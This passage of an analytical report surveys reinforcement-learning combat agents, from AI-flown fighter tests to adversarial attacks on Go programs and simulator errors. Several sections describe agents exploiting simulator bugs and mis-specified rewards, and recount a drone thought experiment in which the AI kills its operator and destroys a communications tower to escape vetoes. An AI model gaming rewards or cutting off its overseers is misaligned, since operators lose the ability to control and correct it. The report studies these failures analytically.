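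The test pilots seem to have valued the flights for much the same reason. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told Fortune that until an agent actually flies, "it's all guesswork", and that any delay in finding this out also delays building useful systems. The pilots at the base knew they might be training their replacements, but they said they would not want to face an enemy with AI-controlled aircraft if their own side had none.

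In May 2024 the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, who said afterwards that he would trust the software with the ability to launch weapons. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the aircraft flew at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet. The flight was a sign of official confidence, but one demonstration with an important passenger is poor evidence of how the software would perform in combat.

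### The Gripen at missile range

Fighters with radar and long-range missiles often shoot before the pilots can see each other. In this beyond-visual-range combat, a pilot has to decide when to close in for a better shot, when to fire, and when to turn away from the enemy's missiles. Peter Nilsson of the Swedish aircraft maker Saab likened it to "supersonic chess" (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*). It is harder to learn than a gun fight because the outcome of a shot may arrive long after the decision to fire, which complicates credit assignment, and because the agent knows the enemy's position only through sensors and reports from elsewhere.

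Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested a learned agent in this kind of combat on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The agent, Centaur, controlled a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) describes the method as self-play reinforcement learning. Centaur received the mission plan, the rules of engagement and data from the aircraft's sensors. It chose the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire when it found an opportunity to shoot. Company executives said it also avoided flight paths that could have turned out badly in a closer fight (Sprenger, 2025, *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge*). A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

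In the third and most demanding flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot and tracked it with live sensor data. According to Saab (2025), the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles between the aircraft, and cut off the data from command and control in some runs. This variety is valuable because many of the simulator experiments tested agents only in a single battle they had practised. Saab did not publish how performance changed across these conditions.

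Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reports that the first two flights were "conducted via a simulator", but Saab and Helsing both describe three real flights. Perhaps the Gripen E flew each time but fought a simulated enemy on the first two flights. That would explain why Saab singled out the third for its real opponent.

None of the companies' statements gives a score. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur in complex missions but does not define the term, and Gandhi's *AI takes over Gripen E fighter jet in dogfight trial* reports that the trial was inconclusive about who did better. The flights therefore show that a policy trained by self-play could control a standard fighter through realistic manoeuvres, but it remains unknown whether its tactics were better than a pilot's.

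The most specific comments on those tactics come from Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, who flew in the Gripen E with Centaur. In Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025), Wandt describes Centaur's behaviour as predictable but also says it used creative tactics, including feints. Self-play could plausibly produce a feint, because the agent trains against an opponent that reacts to what it does. But a turn that looks like a feint from the cockpit may have another cause, such as a change in the sensor data, and neither company has published an analysis that shows which explanation is correct.

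Wandt also said it was "not a given" any longer that a pilot would beat an AI-supported fighter. Some pilots still had a chance, Wandt told reporters, but that would change fast, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. According to Gandhi, Wandt thought pilots would find it especially hard to keep pace when tactics had to be relearned. Wandt's opinions are informed, but Wandt is an executive of the company that sells the aircraft. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, stressed a more modest benefit. In The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, Segertoft says that the pilot remains the commander and that the agent frees them to think about other things.

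### Hours of training, months of preparation

The Gripen project provides one of the few public comparisons between how long it takes to train a combat policy and how long it takes to get one into the air. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that Centaur had flown the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years in a few hours. Helsing's announcement gives a vaguer figure of "decades" of experience in as little as 24 hours.

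It is unclear what a pilot-year means here. If a pilot flies 200 hours a year, 50 years comes to 10,000 hours. If Bordes meant 50 years of continuous flight, it comes to about 438,000 hours, or 44 times as much, so the claim is only a rough measure of the agent's practice. Either amount would be far more than a person flies in a normal career, and simulators can reach it easily by running many fights at once.

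According to Nilsson in Felstead's account, the main integration work began in April 2025, eight weeks before the first flight. Even counting only those eight weeks, preparing the aircraft took at least 50 times as long as 24 hours of training. Helsing and Saab both say the whole project, from defining the scenario to flying, took less than six months.

Eight weeks is very fast for a fighter. It was possible because the Gripen E keeps software such as Centaur separate from the software that controls flight, so engineers can replace one without changing the other. The team could also fly in civil airspace and did not need an experimental aircraft. Now that the connection exists, a retrained policy should need less work than the first one did. Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that Saab's aim in 2025 was to turn software around in "days and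 weeks". Software for ordinary squadrons would also have to pass an armed force's own tests and reviews.

### Several aircraft at once

Each of these dogfights and missile engagements involved only one aircraft flown by a learned agent. In a larger fight, one aircraft can distract an enemy while another gets into position to shoot, but this requires coordination and makes credit assignment harder.

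*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, by Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), describes simulated F-16s that learned to fight in teams, the largest of which had at least ten aircraft. The researchers, from a Swiss AI institute and the science unit of the Swiss defence procurement agency, trained the agents with a multi-agent version of PPO, using a curriculum, self-play, and centralised training with decentralised execution.

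The agents first learned three policies. One attacks aggressively, one tries to get behind the enemy, and one flees. Each aircraft then learned a *commander policy* that chooses among the three. A team of ten therefore has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of orders at any moment, which is still a lot but far fewer than the possible combinations of stick and throttle movements. Möbius and colleagues had trouble getting their ground units to obey orders. The three lower-level policies avoid this problem because an order to flee activates a policy trained to flee.

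In fights of ten against ten, teams with a commander policy won 80 per cent of the time. Their enemies used the same three policies but chose among them at random, attacking 40 per cent of the time, seeking position 40 per cent and fleeing 20 per cent. If both sides had chosen this way, each would have won at most half its fights on average, so the improvement to 80 per cent is a fair measure of how much good choices helped against that enemy. The result doesn't show how well the teams would fight against people, because no competent formation leader would order an aircraft to flee at random.

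The researchers then connected the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use for tactical training. The agents receive the position, direction and speed of each aircraft over a network and send back their next moves. A person in a mock cockpit can fly with the agents or against them, and several people can join mixed teams.

Either the original training simulator or VR-Forces can calculate how an agent's aircraft moves. If the training simulator does it, the agent's aircraft behaves exactly as it did in training, but the person's aircraft may follow slightly different physics. If VR-Forces does it, the agent's aircraft may respond differently than it did in training. A fair trial would need to check that neither arrangement gives one side an advantage.

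Selmonaj and colleagues report no trials against human opponents or in real aircraft. They expect the agents to produce unfamiliar manoeuvres that pilots could learn from, and they plan to collect pilot feedback in later work. They are also building a way to train agents inside VR-Forces, at about ten steps a second. Learning is much slower in a simulator like this, which is built for people. At that speed, one copy would need 46 days to complete the 40 million steps that Goecks and colleagues needed for their ground battle in StarCraft II, though running several copies would shorten this.

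Work on several learned agents in real aircraft is still at an early stage. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of several that the Air Force converted under the VENOM programme. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can hand over or take back control with a switch. With several converted aircraft instead of a single X-62A, the Air Force can test more agents and eventually fly them together.

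DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which concerns combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. The name refers to reinforcing pilots, and the announcement mentions neither reinforcement learning nor any mock combat. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the programme manager at the time, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it. Tests should expand from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that dogfights within visual range have become routine for AI systems.

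In June 2025, Saab and Helsing described similar plans to fly two Gripens against one or two opponents, and to simulate a fight between two AI-enabled Gripens and two flown by people alone. They do not appear to have announced results from either.

In November 2026, several collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to accompany crewed fighters, flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software controlled them. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021, so it has experience with learned tactics. However, engineers can also program a formation and a sequence of attack manoeuvres by hand, and the announcement does not establish which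 method the company used. The flight is good evidence that several uncrewed jets can carry out coordinated tactics, but not that they learned them.

### The Mindgame tournament

Most military experiments so far have lacked a large number of games between a strong program and people with military training. The Army laboratory's StarCraft II comparison, for example, had one human player. The Mindgame Tournament, which the US Marine Corps announced on 14 October, could provide those games. In it, service members, government civilians and defence contractors play against an AI opponent. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that it runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. No results had appeared by early December.

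The players use *Command Professional Edition*, which is related to the commercial wargame that Chance and colleagues used to train their coastal defence agent. The scenarios include drone swarms and aircraft carriers with their escorts. People play online, through a service that Marine Corps University already runs for wargames against human opponents.

The American company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent. The announcement says it uses "computational game-theory techniques" to generate and evaluate plans and adapt them during the game, but does not mention reinforcement learning. Strategy Robot's founder, the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, previously led work on Libratus, a program that beat four leading poker professionals in 2017. Libratus calculated an approximate equilibrium before play and refined it during each hand, without training a neural network. The Mindgame opponent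 may work differently, but a win would not by itself be evidence that reinforcement learning had succeeded.

The contest would still be evidence on whether a machine can find better tactics than officers in a detailed wargame, but how strong that evidence is depends on arrangements that the announcement leaves open. If the scenario favours one side, the winner may win more because of its starting forces than its skill. Marine Corps University deals with this in another competition by having each pair of players fight two games at once, with each player taking one side in the first game and the other side in the second, according to its *Road to the Commandant's Cup*. The same method would work here. With 100 games, an observed win rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, much more precise than AlphaDogfight's five fights allowed.

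A fast game clock could also let a program win with ordinary tactics, because it can give separate orders to every drone in a swarm while a person with a mouse may have time to direct only a few groups. Players in the Commandant's Cup normally have a day or two for each turn, which largely removes that advantage, but Mindgame uses different software and may have a different timetable.

Four months is also long enough for players to study their opponent. If Strategy Robot leaves the program unchanged, players can share what they find and try the same trick repeatedly. A fall in the program's win rate over the winter would then suggest that it had weaknesses people could learn to exploit. If the company updates the program between games, the results will be harder to interpret because improvements by one side could hide improvements by the other.

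The organisers also want the players to learn. After a game, players can ask a language model about the recorded data, their strengths and weaknesses, and how to make better decisions. Its answers could be wrong or merely plausible, so the best check is whether players who follow the advice do better in later games. Because every player has access to the tool, simply comparing early and late results could not separate its effect from that of ordinary practice. Giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of the players at first would make it possible to separate the two.

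## Tests of how learned tactics fail

A policy that wins 95 per cent of its practice battles can lose nearly all its battles after a small change. Researchers have found such failures by testing policies against unfamiliar opponents and by training opponents to beat a particular policy. Most of these tests used games, where thousands of battles are easy to run, so they are better evidence of how policies fail than of how often a military policy would fail. Varied training usually helps, but a good record against familiar opponents is still weak evidence of how a policy will perform against unfamiliar ones.

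### Training against one opponent

Much research on teams of agents uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit and the enemy units follow a script. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added learned opponents. They trained teams with eight algorithms in three ways. Some teams fought only the built-in script, some fought another team that was also learning, and some fought an opponent picked at random from nine fixed opponents, eight of them learned.

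The researchers then matched teams from the second and third groups against teams that had trained only on the built-in opponent. On average, both groups won more often than their opponents. The second group, which had faced a learning opponent, did slightly better than the third, which had faced the fixed nine, but it had also trained for 10 million steps instead of 2 million. The fixed nine may have resembled the teams in the test, which would have inflated the third group's results.

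Varied opponents are harder to beat. Many algorithms win almost every battle against the built-in opponent, but the best of the eight algorithms won only about 80 per cent of its battles against the nine varied opponents. Training against the nine can also make a team slightly worse against the built-in opponent. In battles with eight soldiers a side, a team trained on the built-in opponent beat it every time, but a team trained on the nine did not.

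The largest failure came from adding one enemy soldier, which made the battle five against six. Every algorithm then lost almost all its battles to the opponent that had done worst in even fights, and none won more than half its battles against the nine fixed opponents. Learned teams do well in the same unequal battle when the enemy follows the SMAC script, so a victory over a larger scripted force may be due more to a poor script than to good tactics.

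*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well training against varied strategies carries over to new ones, using SMAX, a similar set of battles. Two standard algorithms won nearly every battle against the default opponent, but their win rates collapsed when the enemy changed its strategy. After training against several strategies, they won about 60 per cent of battles against those strategies and about 20 per cent against new ones.

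The team added a network that inferred from events so far which opponent the agent was facing, but this narrowed the gap only slightly. Kim and colleagues argue that the agents also need to learn which of their own moves change what the enemy does next. For example, if moving two units to the left draws the enemy left, knowing this is useful against any opponent that reacts the same way. Their method gives agents extra reward for such moves, and it improved results against both familiar and unfamiliar strategies. The opponents in these tests reacted to the agents but did not learn.

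An agent trained in a league can still do badly against an unfamiliar opponent. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), a league-trained PPO agent won at least 96 per cent of its games against eight of twelve opponents, but only 1 per cent against one it had never met. A second agent, trained to follow strategic commands chosen by a separate program, won 34 per cent of its games against that opponent and 97 per cent against another unfamiliar one, up from 55 per cent. It built the same light units against nearly every opponent, so the improvement seems to come more from a better general plan than from adapting to each enemy. Both agents had trained on the map used for all the games.

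In *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Ballard (2022) tested whether a red force that had learned to beat one blue strategy could cope with another. Each side had two or five identical units on a map of hexagons. Blue first learned to beat a stationary red force, and red then learned to beat that blue policy. Ballard then made blue's units choose random moves either 25 or 75 per cent of the time, and ran 100 battles for each of 304 trained red forces.

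Red won 32 per cent of these battles on average, and 180 of the 304 red forces won none. Ballard still describes red as "fairly resistant" to changes in blue's strategy, mainly because blue's randomness made no significant difference. The exception was red forces trained with PPO, which appeared to do much worse when blue was more random, but that estimate comes from a statistical model with 45 terms and only 92 runs. The simple correlation between blue's randomness and red's win rate in those runs was 0.04.

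The report does not give red's win rate against the original blue policy, so we can't tell how much worse red did when blue changed. Random moves are also a poor substitute for a new strategy, because they may make blue easier to beat. Ballard adds that red was "highly sensitive" to changes in the simulation, such as a wider map or a larger blue force. But those settings stayed the same throughout each run, so the finding compares red forces trained under different conditions and does not show what happens when conditions change after training.

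### Battles that agents can memorise

SMAC contains 14 battles. In some the sides are equal, in others the enemy has extra units, and a few require a particular trick. In one, six units have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 smaller enemies can't surround them. Good play includes concentrating fire and *kiting*, which means retreating just fast enough that a pursuing enemy does little damage. By 2022 more than 600 papers had cited the benchmark, and the leading algorithms were winning nearly every battle.

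In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much those algorithms needed to observe. They trained agents whose only inputs were which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed, so the agents could not see the enemy, their teammates or their own health. Overall, these agents did much worse than agents with normal observations, but in several battles they did just as well. The approach failed to produce a good policy in only four of the 14 battles.

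A blind policy can win because the battles barely vary. The same units start in the same places every time, so an agent can learn that firing at step 12 and retreating at step 20 works, without learning why. For most of a battle, the step number alone was enough to predict, to within 5 to 10 per cent, a trained network's estimates of how well the team was doing.

The enemy in SMAC was simpler than many researchers had assumed. A line in each map file tells its units to advance towards a fixed point and attack along the way, and that order never changes. SMAC's developers had described the enemy as StarCraft II's built-in AI on the "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that, in three of the battles, changing the difficulty did not affect the enemy's behaviour or the rewards earned by agents acting at random, which matched to at least ten decimal places. The researchers concluded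 that the built-in AI never gives the units any orders.

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to make memorising useless. It picks unit types at random before each battle and varies the starting positions, sometimes placing the agents in the centre with enemies on all sides. Blind policies could not learn to win on any of its maps. Ordinary agents also did worse, winning roughly half their battles when the sides were equal but very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

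The researchers also made a version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, so the agents have to share what they know. Teams of six came close to winning consistently in some of the battles against five enemies when every agent could see all enemies in range, but they struggled to achieve even modest results under the new rule. A real unit that loses its radio link would have a similar problem, so results from simulators with shared vision may be too optimistic.

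Tests with random starting positions show that an agent is responding to the situation, but not that it can handle a new enemy. SMACv2 still uses the game's built-in opponent and draws its test battles from the same random process as its training battles, so it would not reveal the collapse that Kim and colleagues found.

The blind test would be an easy way to check military agents that practised a single battle, such as the Army laboratory's. If a policy that sees only the clock also wins most of the time, the original policy may have learned a fixed sequence of timed actions for that battle rather than a tactic that works elsewhere.

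### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

Researchers can't calculate a policy's exact exploitability in a large game, but they can find a lower limit by freezing the policy and training a new agent to beat it. Even if that agent loses, a better attacker might still beat the policy.

The best-known example comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, though amateurs beat the attacker easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. The attacker wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups, so it lets the ring be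 captured.

Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked, without further training, on other strong Go programs. An enemy may therefore be able to find a weakness in a policy without having a copy of it, by studying another policy that was trained in much the same way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added practice positions based on the attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. They also built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the old type had caused the blind spot. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

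| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | Adjusted ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Practice positions | "Gift" attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack with a small inner group | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack with a long, thin ring | 81% | Under 5% |
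| Different neural network | Adjusted ring attack | 78% | Not given |

The "gift" attack, which was new, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. The others were all variations on the ring. People find these about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn the defenses almost one at a time.

The defences did work against the attacks they were built for. With practice positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds it lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had already met. In those rounds, training attackers to search for unknown weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training defences against known ones.

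Examining more possible continuations before each move also helped KataGo in some cases, so the win rates in the table depend on how many it examined. The attack with the long, thin ring won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Against a version of KataGo from May 2024, however, another ring attack still won 56 per cent when the program examined 65,536. A combat agent that has to act in a fraction of a second couldn't rely on longer searches for protection.

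Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that meets only opponents with its own blind spot never sees anyone exploit it. They suggest training with PSRO or the method behind DeepNash, either of which might discover the ring and train the weakness away, but they did not test this. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Their own attackers could see how the frozen program responded to any position, as often as they liked. In war, an enemy might need to capture or steal a policy to do that, and regular retraining would make that copy less useful.

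League-trained agents have remained exploitable in the tests published so far. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in a two-sided game, in which a PPO exploiter was trained against frozen policies from several methods. The exploiter won 91 to 96 per cent of its games against agents that had learned independently, depending on the side it played, and 94 per cent against league-trained agents. It won more than half its games against every policy, although the policies from league training and PSRO were harder to exploit than one that had learned without an opponent.

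Teams of units can fail just as badly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on trained StarCraft II policies by a neutral party in the battle. Under attack, a team of eight soldiers went from winning 95 per cent of its battles to winning 8 per cent, and a mixed team with a medical aircraft went from 96 per cent to none. Part of the drop may come from the presence of an unfamiliar unit, and comparing the attacker with a neutral unit that moves at random would show how much.

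Another way to find weaknesses is to search for situations instead of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID, a method that generates many different starting situations and keeps those in which a team's policy does badly. MADRID doesn't have to train an attacker, so it is faster than the Go method. A designer could add the situations it finds to the next round of training.

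These results make human trials less reassuring. Pim Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos at Stratego and won one game in 20, but the program may still have a serious weakness. KataGo also looked unbeatable until someone trained an attacker against it. A military policy that does well in months of games against officers should still be tested against an agent trained to exploit it before anyone relies on it.

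### Errors in the simulator

A learning agent doesn't need to look for errors in a simulator, because training makes any profitable action more common. Suppose a bug lets tanks drive across a deep river, and an untrained policy attempts this once in 1,000 chances. If the tanks that cross tend to win, the crossing has a positive advantage. With PPO's limit set at 0.2, an action has no incentive to grow by more than 20 per cent in one cycle. At that rate, it would take about 38 cycles for the crossing to go from a rare accident to a near certainty:

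0.001 × 1.2³⁸ ≈ 1

Sawtell and colleagues reported seven seconds per cycle, so this would take less than five minutes. Real training is less regular, because the agent must find the crossing by chance often enough to learn from it. But the Army laboratory's agent and the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes both found errors of this kind.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, many of them by exploiting a badly specified reward or a gap in the rules. The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because nobody writes up the runs in which nothing odd happened. Exploits are hard to spot because good tactics can also look strange. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unusual that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant. Dharna and colleagues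 argue that the same optimisation process produces both the discoveries and the exploits.

In Go, people can find out whether a surprising move is good by playing on, because the program uses the real rules. A surprising manoeuvre in a simulated battle may depend on a bug in the simulator, and repeating the battle can't reveal this because the bug will be there every time. Someone has to test the manoeuvre in a different simulator or a field exercise, or check it against the physics of the vehicle.

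Wang, Ustun and McGroarty are among the few developers who have published how wrong their simulator is, in *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment* (2025). One of the three works for the US Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command. Their simulator, DECOY, recreates the team shooting game Counter-Strike at about 16 times normal speed. Agents in DECOY decide where to go and which way to face, but they don't aim. Neural networks trained on about 1,500 professional matches estimate who hits whom.

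On matches kept out of the training data, DECOY's first network was right 91 per cent of the time about whether one player would hurt another. The second, which estimates the damage, was off by an average of 14 health points out of 100, even when its input included the true figure. The researchers mostly blame two simplifications: the networks treat each pair of players separately, and they ignore what happened a moment earlier.

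Errors like these may average out when someone replays old matches, but an agent that compares many options will tend to pick the ones the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 firing positions are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by a fixed amount that varies across positions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The position that looks best will be overrated by about 25 points on average, and this expected error grows with the number of positions. The agent may also try positions that professionals never use, for which the networks have little data.

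An agent faces no penalty for wasting or harming anything its simulator leaves out, such as fuel in RET. The AlphaDogfight agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, so it had no reason to learn how to search. If a simulated town has no civilians, an agent that shells it loses only ammunition, and if ammunition is unlimited, it loses nothing. Adding civilians would not change this unless the reward or the rules also protected them. The reward can be wrong even when the simulated world is right. AGAMOTTO's squad could earn almost as much by approaching the enemy as by winning.

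A well-known story about a combat reward describes a test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, although a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator, and when training penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. After news outlets reported this as a real simulation, Hamilton told the society that it had been a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a test.

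The story is therefore not evidence about any actual drone, but its reward mistake is a common one. Suppose the drone earns 10 points per site and the operator forbids attacks on five of them. The drone then gains 50 points by killing the operator, if the simulator allows this and lets it attack freely afterwards. A 40-point penalty for killing the operator would not prevent this. A 100-point penalty would, but the drone could still gain 50 points by destroying the operator's communication tower. A better solution is to make every attack impossible without approval, so that the drone gains nothing by cutting off its operator. Möbius and colleagues similarly removed actions that broke their agent's plan.

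The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to the real world. *Domain randomisation* can reduce it by changing the simulator's settings from one episode to the next. For example, an aircraft might be slightly heavier in one fight and have a noisier radar in another. Training then favours tactics that work across the whole range of weights over those that work only at one exact weight.

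The clearest evidence that randomising training conditions helps comes from robotics. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, randomly varying friction, object size and other properties, and the hand could then turn the faces of a real Rubik's cube. There is less evidence from combat. The Gripen team varied the starting distances and angles in flight, but neither Saab nor DARPA has published a comparison of policies trained with and without randomisation.

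Randomising the physics does not prepare an agent for a new opponent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent trained in the hope that randomisation might do so. The agent practised against only one opponent, inside a learned model of the game that generated randomised sequences of play. It beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an otherwise identical agent trained through self-play.

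## Wartime records and official documents: how fast tactics and doctrine change

When an enemy finds a weakness in a learned policy, developers can retrain it in days, while armies often take years to replace a manual. But training is only one step in getting a new tactic to the front, and may not be the slowest. The public evidence from recent wars is mostly of people changing tactics, radios and software themselves. There seems to be no confirmed case of an armed force fielding multi-unit tactics developed through reinforcement learning.

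### Three speeds

During an engagement, a frozen policy chooses each action in a fraction of a second. It can react to the enemy and switch between tactics it already has, but it learns nothing new until developers retrain it between engagements, which takes hours to weeks. Doctrine usually changes over years.

Claims about machine speed often confuse these. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the defence contractor Scale AI, as writing that with AI agents in charge "battle strategies will adapt in real time". A frozen policy can adapt in real time only while the enemy behaves roughly as its training opponents did. Adding one enemy soldier was enough to defeat the learned teams that Li and colleagues tested in StarCraft.

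Decisions can also become faster while tactics stay the same. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used a language model to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, but a longer target list does not change how aircraft fight their way to the targets.

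The clearest dated example of adaptation in Ukraine is Russia's jamming of the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS and has no learned policy. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in written testimony in March 2024 that the shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Patt also estimated that a new weapon stays at its best for about two weeks, though this is a rule of thumb because weapons differ greatly in how easily an enemy can counter them.

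*Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a contest over drone jamming in which each side keeps adapting to the other and operators exploit momentary gaps. Some crews now steer drones through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. An "update" may be a new frequency, a cable or new software, so an average update time would mean little. Ukraine also does not appear to have published the dated records needed to calculate one.

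Changes in doctrine are better documented than changes in tactics. The U.S. Army published its manual on countering drones, ATP 3-01.81, in April 2017 and replaced it in August 2023, 18 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Army issued editions of its main operations manual, FM 3-0, in October 2017, October 2022 and March 2025. In 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision resulted from years of study, according to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state-media summary of Western reports.

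The gap between two editions of a manual can be longer than the time it took to write the second, because a manual that still works does not need replacing. Units also have faster ways to learn, such as visiting instructors and procedures they write themselves. An article about AI targeting on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, offers five draft procedures for units because the formal doctrine cycle has not yet produced any.

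Policy on autonomous weapons has changed even more slowly. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on these weapons, in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023.

| Process | Time | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| One decision by a frozen policy | About 0.03 seconds | Generals.io agent on a laptop |
| Training a policy from scratch | 7 days | Generals.io agent; leaves out earlier experiments and work on the simulator |
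| Updating a policy after a rule change | 8 days at most | OpenAI Five before its match against Team OG; the new rules were available in full |
| Connecting a first policy to a fighter | 8 weeks | Gripen E; main integration work only, from a company account |
| Flight-testing learned agents | About 10 months | 21 flights of the X-62A; research flights, not operational tests before fielding |
| Countering a guided shell in Ukraine | 6 weeks | Patt's testimony; one weapon |
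| Updating drone software in Ukraine | No reliable average | No published series of dates |
| Replacing the U.S. Army's counter-drone manual | 6 years 4 months | Time between editions, not time spent writing |
| Replacing FM 3-0 | 5 years, then 2 years 5 months | Time between editions, not time spent writing |
| Replacing Directive 3000.09 | 10 years 2 months | From the original to the 2023 text |

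The table has no row for operational testing, in which an armed force tries out a weapon under realistic conditions before fielding it, because Directive 3000.09 sets no standard length for such testing. The X-62A flights are the closest public example of it for a learned combat policy.

A developer could repeat the week-long Generals.io training about 125 times between the last two editions of FM 3-0. That ratio is not a fair comparison of speed, because a training run changes only one program and a manual has to change the habits of a whole army. It would be fairer to measure the time from when the enemy does something new to when one's own side fights differently. A unit that warns its neighbours by radio may adapt within hours. A team with a learned policy first has to gather data, correct the simulator, and train, test and install the new policy, and nobody has published a wartime figure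 for the whole process.

### Battlefield data and drone software

Both sides in Ukraine treat combat recordings as a resource for AI. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine has given British companies access to its battlefield data through a programme called Avengers AI Labs. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). Russia's defence ministry says that more than 40 organisations have joined its own platform for sharing combat data with drone developers, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

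Footage is well suited to training target recognition. People mark the vehicles in each image, and a network learns to find them in new ones. Developers can also train software to work out a drone's position from images of the ground below, or to keep a moving vehicle in the centre of the picture. A drone with these abilities can finish its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. But someone still has to make the tactical decisions of how many drones to send, from which directions and in what order.

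Learning tactics from footage is much harder. Suppose 1,000 recordings show three drones attacking a tank from the same side, and 400 of the attacks succeed. The recordings give a success rate for that tactic but no information about attacking from two sides, because nobody tried it. A reinforcement learning agent needs to try the alternative and see what happens, so it needs a simulator. Recordings can make the simulator more accurate, but substantial errors can remain, as they did in the Counter-Strike simulator DECOY.

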